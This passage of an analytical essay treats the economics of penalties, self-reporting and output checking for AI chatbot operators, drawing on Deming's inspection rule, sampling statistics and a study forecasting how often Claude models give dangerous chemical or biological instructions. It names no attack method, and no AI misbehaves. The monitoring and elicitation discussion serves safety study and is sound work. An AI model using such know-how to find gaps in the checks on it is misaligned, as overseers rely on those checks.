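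In Cooter's account, a price varies with the harm and ignores the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on intent. Many of the laws discussed above mix the two. Illinois charges by the number of people affected, but five times as much for an intentional violation as for a negligent one. Oregon's formula in *Ringo* looks like a price, since each false item adds a fixed sum regardless of the lawyer's intent, yet Lagesen described the conduct as a breach of professional duty. Migotti (2015) goes further than Cooter, arguing in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties are not prices.

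For AI firms, a prohibition may turn into a price in practice. Craswell points out that if a defendant cannot rule out liability by complying, every increase in the penalty affects its behavior. No operator of a language model can guarantee that it will never produce a harmful reply, so a law that forbids every harmful reply leaves the operator to decide how many to pay for. A legislature that wants a real prohibition has to forbid something the firm can avoid with certainty. For example, a lawyer using an AI tool that might invent a case can always look up every citation before filing.

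### Late parents in Haifa

Putting a price on bad behavior may also change how people think about it. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks in early 1998, the researchers only counted how many parents arrived late. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers, charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child if they were ten or more minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of the 17th week and kept counting until the 20th.

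| Average late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled after the centers began fining late parents, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. The contract had set a closing time without saying what would happen to parents who missed it. Gneezy and Rustichini think parents had limited their lateness for fear of something worse than a fine, such as the center excluding their child. On their account, parents concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and removing it did not restore the fear.

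The fine was also small. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect that a very large one would have ended lateness. The result could also be unusual, since the study fined parents at only six centers in one part of one city. Researchers later used online surveys to ask people what they would do in the day-care situation and in a similar one about income tax. In the survey answers, fines reduced violations, people returned to their earlier behavior when the fines ended, and there was little sign that fines had displaced social motives. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behavior, but the conflict is a good reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

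A firm with lawyers and accountants probably treats small fines as costs already, so it has less of a social norm to lose. It could still learn from a published schedule what each failure will cost. Before *Ringo*, a careless lawyer in Oregon might have feared almost any penalty, and afterwards might conclude that an invented citation costs $500. A regulator can prevent this by making clear that it may do more than collect fines. Cruise's permits, for example, were worth far more to the company than the penalties it later paid.

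### Reasons not to look

The analysis so far has treated q, the chance of a penalty, as outside the firm's control, but in practice the firm has a lot of influence over it because it usually holds the logs. Suppose 100 failures escape in a month, users' complaints bring ten of them to a regulator's attention, and the firm pays $10,000 in penalties. If the firm searches its own logs, it finds 90 of the 100. If the regulator can demand the results and penalize every failure in them, the expected bill rises to $91,000. Even if the search helps the firm halve its failures, the firm will pay about $45,500 a month, more than four times what it paid before the search.

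A record can also show that the firm knew about a fault. If the firm leaves the fault in place and it harms someone again, a court may treat the later failures as willful. OSHA's maximum penalty is ten times as large for willful violations.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyzes this problem for companies whose employees break the law. It separates preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely that the authorities will punish misconduct. A company that pays for every violation has a clear reason to invest in prevention but a weaker reason to investigate, since investigation may deter employees but also exposes the company to more penalties. The firm's reluctance to create evidence against itself carries over to AI, but the analysis of deterring employees doesn't, because the threat of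 prosecution can't deter an AI model.

Workplace injury data give some idea of what happens when organizations record their own failures. American employers keep injury logs under OSHA's rules and report from them to a national survey. *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that researchers who compared survey cases with workers' compensation records in selected states estimated that between 20% and 70% of cases were missing from the survey. The estimates vary by method and state, and other analyses put the undercount lower. OSHA ran a special enforcement program on record-keeping from 2009 to 2012 to address the problem (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017, *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses*).

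Fear of penalties does not explain all of this. *New Study Points to Significant Underreporting of Injuries* (Robinson, 2014) reports that up to 90% of surveyed employers broke the record-keeping rules, while 38% under-reported injuries. If so, many broke the rules without lowering their injury count, which looks more like confusion than concealment.

The closest figure for AI comes from Bajaj, who found that 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages, was silent. This makes sense, because ordinary alarms detect crashes but not confident wrong answers.

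The 53% figure is rough. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer labeled 20 of them and agreed every time, but only on the type of failure. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from 1999 that few people would call AI. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. They are not random, because court records and regulatory filings favor severe harm, and the data cannot include failures that nobody has noticed.

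The figure also doesn't show that firms chose not to look. But Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could have revealed from those that a known kind of monitor would have caught if installed. In three of the six categories, Bajaj puts most failures in the second group. Firms may have left out those monitors to save money, by mistake, or because they preferred not to know, and public records rarely show which.

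### Discounts, records and audits

One remedy is to penalize firms less for failures they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how large the discount has to be. If an offender who stays quiet faces a penalty s with probability q, reporting is worthwhile only if the reduced penalty is no more than q × s. For a $1,000 penalty and a 10% chance of detection, the reduced penalty can be at most $100. A 50% discount would be too small, because the firm would pay $500 for certain to avoid an expected penalty of $100.

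The discount works rather well when combined with the multiplier. If the regulator raises the full penalty to $10,000 but charges $1,000 for each failure the firm reports, the firm has no reason to stay quiet and still stops at 50 failures. The regulator saves money because it no longer has to inspect firms that have reported their failures. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any scheme without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that deters equally well and costs less to enforce, as long as reports cost nothing to process.

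Reports cost money to process, and AI firms could have many to file. In Kaplow and Shavell's formula, when the chance of inspection is 10%, self-reporting saves money only if processing a report costs less than a ninth as much as an inspection. They use this to explain why nobody expects drivers to report every improper left turn. A monthly count of minor chatbot failures would be much cheaper to handle than a separate report on each.

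Kaplow and Shavell's model also assumes that offenders generally know what they have done, but an AI firm often has to pay to find out. If the penalty for staying silent averages $100 per failure and searching the logs costs $20 for each failure found, the penalty for a reported failure would have to fall from $100 to $80 for reporting to cost the firm no more than silence. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts for reporting were often modest even where detection was far from certain, and thought this was one reason people do not report.

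Too large a discount for self-reporting removes the financial incentive to prevent failures. By 1996, some American states were giving companies immunity for environmental violations that they had found, disclosed and corrected themselves. A chatbot operator with that kind of immunity could report all 100 of its failures each month and pay nothing.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore favor high penalties, with a reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Those firms would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. Suppose each failure causes $1,000 of harm, and monitoring costs $100 per failure and raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50%. A firm that monitors should pay $2,000 for each detected failure, so its expected cost per failure is $1,100 including the monitoring. A firm that doesn't monitor must then pay more than $11,000 per detected failure, or it would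 save money by not monitoring. If it also paid $2,000, its expected cost would be only $200 per failure. Arlen and Kraakman thought that neither the federal sentencing guidelines nor the states' protections for environmental audits got these incentives right.

Regulators can also penalize firms for not recording failures. If recording a failure costs a firm $1,000 and outside auditors reread 5% of its conversations, the penalty for each unrecorded failure they find has to be at least $20,000 to remove the financial incentive to hide failures. Publishing the records may also help. The American Public Health Association (APHA) notes that OSHA has begun to publish much more detailed injury data from employers, which gives researchers a chance to spot implausible gaps.

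A duty to record failures still depends on the firm noticing them, so a duty to keep the conversations themselves would be harder to evade. Auditors could then draw their own sample instead of relying on what the firm had chosen to look for. They would need some independence, because an auditor that hopes to be rehired has an incentive to find few failures. Users would also lose some privacy. But if a firm deletes conversations after a week, auditors cannot tell from its logs whether it is protecting users or destroying evidence.

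## How much of the traffic to check

An auditor who rereads 5% of a firm's conversations finds failures after users have seen them. The firm can also check replies before they go out and stop the bad ones. Each check costs money, so the firm has to decide what share of replies to check. Manufacturers had the same problem with incoming parts, and under fairly broad conditions the cheapest policy is to check either everything or nothing.

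### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. E. Deming, an American statistician known for his work with Japanese manufacturers, explained this rule in *Out of the Crisis*, published in Spanish as *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*. Suppose that checking a task costs k and always reveals a failure, and that an escaped failure costs c. An unchecked task then has an expected cost of p × c, so checking is cheaper when

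p > k/c.

The break-even rate is k/c. If a check costs $1 and an escaped failure costs $1,000, that rate is 1 in 1,000.

When every task carries the same risk, the right choice for one task is the right choice for all of them. The total expected cost of N tasks is

N × [coverage × k + (1 − coverage) × p × c].

Each extra percentage point of coverage changes this total by the same amount, so the total is always lowest at either 0% or 100% coverage. Checking half the tasks gives a total exactly halfway between those of the best and worst policies.

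Deming describes a television manufacturer that spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit it bought. Only about 1.5 in 10,000 were defective, and replacing a defective one later cost $30. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1 in 100 were defective, so the manufacturer should have tested none. With at least 60 circuits in each set, the tests wasted almost $18 per television, nearly 10% of the manufacturing cost. The engineer in charge thought that testing everything made statistics unnecessary.

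SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists several assumptions behind the rule. The manufacturer considers one kind of part at a time, keeps spares, and tests the finished product before shipping it. A defective part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. A chatbot operator usually has no final test, so a missed failure reaches a user and can't be repaired. For products that the manufacturer can only scrap or downgrade, Deming raises the break-even rate to k/(c × (1 − p)). At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, this adjustment makes almost no difference.

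The result also applies to production lines with several inspection points. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, which appeared before Deming's book, shows that under certain conditions the cheapest plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at each stage.

Papadakis (1985) analyzed several manufacturing cases and found that practice matched the rule, and that checking everything had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop checking, but in several of the cases they still had not done so after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. The cases may not be typical, but they suggest that a firm should not treat full checking as a temporary expense while its model improves.

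More generally, the cheapest policy is to check either every task or none if failures are independent and equally likely in every task, and the total cost is the sum of the costs for each task. The check can be imperfect, as long as its errors are also independent. A per-instance penalty satisfies the condition on costs, but a per-incident penalty does not, because the cost of one escaped failure then depends on whether there are others. The result can also fail when checking one task reveals something about the unchecked tasks.

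### Missed failures and false alarms

A check with catch rate d prevents an expected loss of p × d × c. It may also flag good replies, and someone then has to review them or the user loses a useful answer. If the check wrongly flags a share a of good tasks and each false alarm costs h, checking pays when

p × d × c > k + (1 − p) × a × h.

The running example has 10 million conversations a month, 100 failures and a penalty of $1,000 per failure. Checking every conversation with d = 0.9 stops 90 failures and saves $90,000, or 0.9 cents per check. The firm should therefore check everything if a check costs half a cent, which would leave it $40,000 ahead, and check nothing if a check costs two cents.

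False alarms can easily use up the 0.9 cents. If the check wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 and each review costs $1, false alarms cost 0.1 cents per conversation, so running the check must cost less than 0.8 cents. If it wrongly flags one in 100, false alarms cost 1 cent per conversation, and even a free check would lose money.

The catch rate can also reverse a decision. William Latzko, then at the Irving Trust Company in New York, gave Deming an example in which checking a bank transaction costs 25 cents and correcting an error later costs $500. About one transaction in 1,000 contains an error, twice the break-even rate of 1 in 2,000, so Deming recommends checking them all. But he adds that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half, each check saves 25 cents on average, which is what it costs. Deming prefers to have two people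 do the calculation separately and let a machine compare their results, since they would rarely make the same mistake.

Deming suggests comparing a cheap test with a better one by putting 200 items through both and counting the disagreements. That works when a few percent of parts are defective, but in the running example, 200 ordinary conversations would almost certainly contain no failures. A firm would have to plant known failures to find out how many its check misses, and planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones.

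Checking also competes with prevention. In the earlier calculation, the firm spent $34,657 a month to halve its failures to 50 and expected another $50,000 in penalties, for a total of $84,657. After that improvement, a check is worth only 0.45 cents, so a manager would reject one that costs 0.6 cents. But if the firm dropped the prevention program and checked everything for $60,000, ten failures would escape and the total cost would be $70,000. The firm therefore has to compare the total costs of whole plans, because judging the check on its own gives the wrong answer here.

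For a larger firm, prevention has the advantage over checking if the cost of prevention doesn't grow with traffic. A firm with a billion conversations a month that has cut its failures to 50 would gain less than 0.005 cents from each check.

### The cost of an escaped failure

Under a per-instance penalty, the firm can look up c, but the total cost of an escaped failure also includes lost business. Deming thought his rule would work for failures that reach customers if anyone knew what they cost. He had already written in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness or on the business the customer takes elsewhere. His book gives the example of a customer annoyed by a cheap toaster who later steers a large contract to another manufacturer. He also refused to use cost-benefit analysis to design any product that might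 injure or kill someone.

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, agrees that the rule is logically sound, but objects that most of the cost of a defect is damage to reputation, which is hard to quantify. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, notes that the same analyst can get completely different results by including slightly different costs. Without good information, an analyst may overestimate the cost of a defect to be safe, and the rule then nearly always leads to checking everything.

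A firm can avoid part of this problem by working backwards from the price of a check. In the running example, a one-cent check at d = 0.9 pays for itself if an escaped failure costs more than $1,111, ignoring false alarms. The manager only needs to judge whether the cost exceeds that threshold. The penalty alone is $1,000, so anything over $111 in lost business would be enough. Adding the $5,000 in expected lost business from the earlier reputation example would make each check worth 5.4 cents.

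Rare failures can also justify a check. If one conversation in 10 million includes a reply that encourages a child to self-harm, and each such reply has an expected cost to the firm of $5 million, a check that catches 90% of them is worth 45 cents per conversation. The $5 million estimate is much less certain than a statutory penalty, but it would have to be more than 45 times too high for a one-cent check to cost more than it saves.

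### Coverage under a per-incident penalty

If the firm instead pays $10 million once for any number of failures in a month, the same check is almost worthless. Full coverage at d = 0.9 reduces expected escaped failures from 100 to 10, but as with prevention, that saves only $454, or less than 0.005 cents per check.

At d = 0.999, checking all traffic leaves an expected 0.1 failures a month, and most months have none. The expected bill falls by about $9 million, so the firm could pay up to 90 cents per check. The next table shows how much this better check saves at different levels of coverage, assuming that failures are independent and all become public.

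| Coverage | Expected escaped failures | Saved under per-instance penalty | Saved under per-incident penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | $49,950 | less than one cent |
| 90% | 10.1 | $89,910 | $415 |
| 95% | 5.1 | $94,905 | $61,273 |
| 99% | 1.1 | $98,901 | $3.3 million |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | $99,800 | $8.2 million |
| 100% | 0.1 | $99,900 | $9.0 million |

Under the per-incident penalty, stopping one failure helps only if no others get through. The first nine million checks therefore save $415 in total, while the last 100,000 save $5.7 million, or $57 each. A firm with a limited budget would waste nearly all of it by checking half its traffic.

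The cheapest policy is still to check everything or nothing, but now because checks become more valuable as coverage rises. If checking 90% of the traffic saves money overall, checking all of it saves even more. A small trial would save almost nothing, so the firm has to compare the cost of checking everything with the full saving.

The same applies when a firm uses several checks in a row. If three checks each catch 90% of the failures that reach them, and their misses are independent, together they catch 99.9%. The first saves $454, the second about $3.7 million and the third about $5.4 million. A manager who tried only the first would probably conclude that checking doesn't work. But independence is a strong assumption, because two checks built on the same language model may well miss the same replies.

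### If most failures stay private

All these per-incident figures change if few escaped failures become public. If only one in 1,000 does, the firm expects 0.1 public failures a month without checks, instead of 100, and its expected bill is $951,626. Full coverage at d = 0.9 reduces the expected bill to $99,502. The table shows the most the firm should pay per check at full coverage.

| Penalty and catch rate | Every failure becomes public | 1 in 1,000 becomes public |
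|---|---|---|
| Per-instance, d = 0.9 | 0.9 cents | 0.0009 cents |
| Per-instance, d = 0.999 | 1 cent | 0.001 cents |
| Per-incident, d = 0.9 | 0.0045 cents | 8.5 cents |
| Per-incident, d = 0.999 | 90 cents | 9.5 cents |

When failures rarely become public, the per-instance penalty gives the firm almost no reason to check, but the per-incident penalty gives it a good reason to use even a mediocre check, because the firm has a realistic chance of avoiding the penalty. A much better check adds only one cent to the value.

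In this case too, the saving is roughly proportional to the share of traffic checked. Checking half the traffic at d = 0.9 saves about $416,000, 49% of the saving from checking all of it. Baudin describes a similar case, a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with a known defect rate of three per million. A day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of having no defects. If the factory inspects 260 of the parts and finds nothing wrong, the chance rises only to 99.7%. Inspecting about a quarter of the parts removes about a quarter of a small risk, so the factory would have to inspect every part to remove the risk completely.

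With half the traffic checked at d = 0.9, 55 failures a month still reach users, although the firm expects to be penalized for one only about every 18 months.

### Coverage under caps and thresholds

Under the cap described earlier, the firm pays $1,000 per failure, up to $100,000 a month. If it expects 200 failures a month, checking half its traffic at d = 0.9 leaves an expected 110, so the bill usually stays at the cap and the expected saving is about $1,000. Checking all the traffic leaves an expected 20 failures and saves about $80,000. A cap therefore makes partial coverage unattractive for a firm whose penalties would otherwise be well above it.

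Checking only part of the traffic makes more sense under an error-rate threshold. Suppose the same firm pays $100,000 only if more than 100 conversations fail in a month. Checking 70% of the traffic reduces expected failures from 200 to 74, and the expected fine falls below $200. Checking the other three million conversations could save no more than that, so the firm would stop at about 70%, even though the unchecked conversations are just as risky as the rest.

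### One step below full coverage in robot control

*The Unexpired Plan* (Zhao and Scherer, 2026), a robotics paper, shows how quickly escaped failures can multiply when coverage drops slightly below 100%. The robots in the study were controlled by diffusion policies, AI models that repeatedly generate a short plan of movements. Generating each plan takes a lot of computing, so engineers use shortcuts such as reusing earlier calculations. A bad shortcut can make the robot's next movements worse.

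The check compares the shortcut's output with the unused part of the last full plan. This takes almost no extra computation because the robot has already computed that plan. A full plan lasts two to five control calls, depending on the robot policy and task. If the robot computes a new full plan as soon as the old one runs out, it can check every shortcut. If it waits one call longer, one shortcut in each cycle goes unchecked because there is no plan left to compare it with.

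Zhao and Scherer calculated that this one extra call multiplies the expected number of damaged movements by 5.4 to 15.5, but makes the robot's computing at most 1.43 times faster. The multiple is so large because the check misses only about 4.5% of bad shortcuts. When a full plan lasts two calls, waiting for a third leaves half of the shortcuts unchecked, and none of the damage from those is prevented.

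The multiples come from a formula that uses a miss rate measured by injecting bad movements into simulated runs. The formula assumes that the two parts of the check miss failures independently. Without that assumption, the multiple is still at least four.

Full coverage is not necessarily worthwhile, even if reducing it would multiply the number of escaped failures. If the firm in the running example used a check that catches 95.5% of failures, reducing coverage from 100% to 80% would increase escaped failures from 4.5 to 23.6, about five times as many. Under a per-instance penalty, this adds $19,100 in penalties and saves two million checks. If a check costs more than about one cent, the firm should therefore make the reduction, and by the same reasoning it should stop checking altogether.

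The robots could often tolerate some extra damage too. With the check switched off, they succeeded almost as often as without any shortcuts on three of the four combinations of policy and task, as long as they kept computing full plans on schedule. Zhao and Scherer estimate that waiting one more call would have been safe on those three, and up to 1.22 times faster. They kept full coverage because nobody can know before deployment how often a shortcut will do damage.

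After finalizing the design of the check, they tested it on a fifth task, inserting a peg into a tight hole. Across 6,000 simulated attempts, the success rate fell by 6.7 percentage points with the check off and by 0.2 points with every shortcut checked. This is better evidence for full coverage than the calculated multiples, because the test measured whether the robot completed the task.

### Checking by risk group

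Some chatbot conversations are riskier than others. A firm that can sort them by risk should apply the break-even rule to each group separately. Deming gives the same advice to a factory with two suppliers. If the factory can keep their parts apart, it may need to inspect all the parts from one supplier and none from the other.

Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million conversations concern health and produce 80 of the 100 failures. The other 9.8 million produce 20. A check costs two cents and catches 90% of failures, and the penalty is $1,000 per failure. Checking a health conversation then avoids 36 cents in expected penalties, and checking any other conversation avoids less than 0.2 cents.

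| Policy | Cost of checks | Penalties saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random 2% | $4,000 | $1,800 | −$2,200 |
| Check all health conversations | $4,000 | $72,000 | $68,000 |
| Check everything | $200,000 | $90,000 | −$110,000 |

The firm should check 2% of its traffic overall, by checking all of one group and none of the other. If it looked only at its average failure rate, it would check nothing and lose the $68,000.

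At a tenth of a cent per conversation, sorting would cost $10,000, leaving a net saving of $58,000. If sorting also missed a quarter of the health conversations and the failures in them, the net saving would fall to $41,000, which is still far better than any policy without sorting.

A firm can also use a cheap check to select what gets an expensive one. Deming describes a factory with an accurate test that costs $1.20 and a rough one that costs 10 cents. The factory adjusts the rough test so that it never passes a defective part, which means it also rejects many good ones. If it rejects 40% of parts and only those go on to the accurate test, the factory saves 62 cents per part, about half the cost of testing every part accurately. An AI firm could use a small model in the same way, but a small model that never passes a harmful reply is much harder to build than a rough test for a metal part.

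Sorting works badly under a per-incident penalty when every failure becomes public. Even if the firm checked all the health conversations, 28 failures would escape each month, eight from that group and 20 from the rest. The firm would almost certainly pay the $10 million anyway. If only one escaped failure in 1,000 becomes public, sorting is worthwhile again. Checking the health conversations costs $4,000 and reduces the expected bill by about $676,000. Checking everything else too would reduce the bill by another $177,000 but cost $196,000.

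Risk can vary over time as well as by topic. The bad update in the earlier example arrives in one month out of 100 and spoils 10,000 conversations, so a check is worth 90 cents during that month and nothing during the others. Papadakis notes that Deming's rule assumes that the process is continuously monitored and that no batches were made while it was out of control. A bad update breaks that assumption, so a firm has good reason to check far more of its traffic just after a release. The firm can also withdraw the update once the first failures appear, which prevents many more failures than the checks catch.

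### Too few reviewers

A firm may be unable to check everything worth checking, especially if people do the checks. If its reviewers can read 100,000 conversations a month, they should read only health conversations, where they would stop 36 failures, compared with about one if they read a random selection from all traffic. If some conversations take longer to read, the firm should rank conversations by expected saving per minute instead of per conversation.

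Asking the reviewers to read faster may not help. If they catch 90% of failures when they read 100,000 health conversations but only 40% when they read all 200,000, reading everything stops 32 failures instead of 36. The all-or-none rule assumes that the catch rate stays the same however much of the traffic is checked, which is more plausible for software than for human reviewers, who get tired.

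Checking the 100,000 unread health conversations would prevent another $36,000 in penalties a month, so hiring more reviewers saves money if they cost less than that.

### An uncertain failure rate

The rule also requires a reasonably accurate estimate of the failure rate. Puntel points out that a factory has to inspect parts to estimate the rate before it can decide whether to inspect them, and has to repeat the estimate because the rate may change. Close to the break-even rate, choosing the wrong policy costs little because both policies cost about the same. Deming would check everything when the rate is that close, to gather information as quickly as possible.

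When a supplier's quality is unpredictable, Deming recommends rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 dissertation at New York University. The factory inspects every item if a defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and none if a defect costs less than ten times as much. In between, it inspects 200 items from each delivery and inspects the rest only if it finds a defect.

These cutoffs would not suit a chatbot that very rarely fails. If a check costs one cent and the penalty is $1,000, a failure costs 100,000 times as much as a check, so Orsini's rules require full coverage. But with 1 failure in 100,000 and d = 0.9, each check saves only 0.9 cents on average, and full coverage loses $10,000 a month.

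Checking a small share of the traffic first can be better than checking all or none of it. Suppose a firm handles 10 million conversations a month, and a new update has a 90% chance of failing in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and a 10% chance of failing in 1 of every 1,000. Each check costs two cents, checks catch 90% of failures, and the penalty is $1,000 per failure. The firm's expected monthly cost is $1.09 million if it checks nothing and $309,000 if it checks everything.

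The firm could instead check the first 100,000 conversations for $2,000. It would expect to catch about one failure if the update is good and 90 if it is bad, so it could easily tell which it has. If it then checks the rest only when the update is bad, its expected cost is about $211,000. Nearly half of this comes from the 1,000 failures that full checking would miss if the update is bad, and the firm could avoid almost all of those by withdrawing the update.

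Even a firm well below the break-even rate should therefore keep checking a few conversations. SPC for Excel similarly warns factories that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process remains stable.

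## When a sample is enough

Reading a small sample of conversations is enough if a firm only needs to estimate how often its system fails or notice when that rate changes, but it stops almost none of the failures. In the running example, a random 1% sample covers 100,000 of the month's 10 million conversations and contains, on average, one of the 100 failures. The firm therefore stops about 1% of its failures at best, and none if reviewers read the replies after users have seen them.

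### Estimating the failure rate

The accuracy of an estimate depends on how many failures the sample contains, and hardly at all on the share of traffic it covers. Suppose the system failed in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. A 1% sample would contain about 100 of the month's 10,000 failures. A firm that found exactly 100 could be 95% confident that it should expect between 8,100 and 12,200 failures a month. A firm with a billion conversations and the same failure rate could estimate its rate just as accurately from a sample of the same size, 100,000 conversations, which is only 0.01% of its traffic.

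At the actual rate of 1 in 100,000, the sample is much less useful. A firm that found one failure could conclude only that it should expect between three and 560 a month. To get within about 20% of the true figure, it would need to find around 100 failures, which means reading all 10 million conversations.

### A sample with no failures

A firm often finds no failures in its sample. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n and lower when p is higher, so a firm that finds no failures can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300,000 independent conversations without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

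How many clean conversations a firm needs depends on its penalty schedule. The table shows three claims it might want to support.

| Claim | Rate to show | Clean conversations needed | Traffic this represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-cent check that catches 90% of failures costs more than it saves, at $1,000 per failure | below 1 in 90,000 | 270,000 | less than a day |
| The chance of any failure in a month is under 5% | below 5 in a billion | 580 million | almost five years |
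| The firm should expect one failure every 200 months | below 1 in 2 billion | 6 billion | 50 years |

The first claim matters when each failure is penalized separately, because the firm then only has to know whether its failure rate is above or below the break-even rate. If its true rate is 1 in a million, it has about a 76% chance of getting the sample it needs, one with no failures, and the sample costs $2,700.

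The other two matter under a per-incident penalty. To keep the monthly chance of any failure below 5%, the firm has to expect fewer than about 0.051 failures a month. To show this, a firm of any size needs a sample of 58 times its monthly number of conversations, without a single failure. The last row is the level at which the firm stopped paying for prevention when it faced a $10 million penalty per incident. The firm could aim for that level but could never confirm by sampling that it had reached it.

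After a single failure, the firm would need about 925 million conversations with no further failures to support the second claim, instead of 580 million with none. It would also have to keep the same model for the whole period, since clean results from one version are weak evidence about the next. Simulated conversations would be faster, but they would help only if they resembled what real users type.

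### Correcting for an imperfect check

These calculations assume that the check makes no mistakes. For a real check, with catch rate d and a share a of good replies wrongly flagged, the share of all replies that it flags is

f = p × d + (1 − p) × a.

Solving for p gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests and call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (f − a) / (d − a).

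Suppose a firm checks 10,000 replies, of which 200 are bad. Its check catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, so it flags 180 bad replies and 98 good ones, or 2.78% of the total. If the firm used 2.78% as its failure rate, it would overestimate the true rate by 39%. It can correct for the check's errors by calculating (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which gives the true rate of 2%.

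The correction works badly when failures are rare. In the running example, the same check would flag about 100,000 good replies a month and 90 bad ones. If the firm believed the false-alarm rate was 1% when it was really 1.01%, it would estimate 12 failures per 100,000 conversations instead of one. If the rate was really 0.99%, the estimate would be negative.

The firm can avoid this by having people read every flagged reply. They would discard the false alarms and confirm the 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by the catch rate of 0.9 then gives the true total of 100. This takes 100,000 readings a month rather than 10 million. The rule of three needs a similar adjustment. If a check catches 90% of failures and finds none in n conversations, the firm can claim only that the rate is below 3/(0.9 × n).

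### Forecasting failures before they occur

Few firms can collect 580 million clean conversations before a release. The rule of three gives every clean reply equal weight, even though some are closer to failure than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a harmless reply may produce a harmful one next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. They used the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts would be in a much larger set.

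They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the prompts. Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts tested. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In practice, this means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this illustration it halves:

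| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Chance that it produces a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A firm that tested 1,000 of these prompts once each would probably see no harmful replies. But among 100,000 such prompts, it should expect one that draws a harmful reply about one time in seven.

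In the main experiment, Jones and his coauthors forecast how likely Claude models from 2024 were to give instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

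For a per-incident penalty, the most relevant forecast is the chance of at least one harmful reply across the whole deployment. Forecasts of that chance based on 1,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20, so a firm that forecast a 0.25% chance of failure in a month could easily face a 5% chance. Such forecasts are accurate enough to give an early warning, but not to show that a system is safe.

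Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test with repeated replies from one model, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, and the prompts in both came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic as well, where the operator could see from a rising maximum that a failure was becoming likely. A firm could then recalculate as its users' behavior changed.

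### Mood's result

People also use a sample to judge the conversations that nobody checked. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved that this is impossible when every item fails independently at a fixed, known rate, because the number of failures in the sample is then unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch.

Suppose the firm knows that its failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and finds five failures in its 1% sample instead of the expected one. It should still expect 99 failures in the other 9.9 million conversations. The extra failures were bad luck and do not change the rate, just as five heads in a row do not change the odds of the next toss. This is why checking only part of the traffic is never the cheapest policy when the rate is fixed and known, as in Deming's all-or-none rule.

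If a batch contains a fixed number of failures, finding more in a sample means fewer remain in the rest. For example, if a tester has planted exactly 100 failures, finding five leaves 95. But if the failure rate varies from batch to batch, finding more failures in a sample suggests that the rest of the batch has more too. A firm that updates its model is usually in this second situation, because it can't be sure that the new version fails as rarely as the old one.

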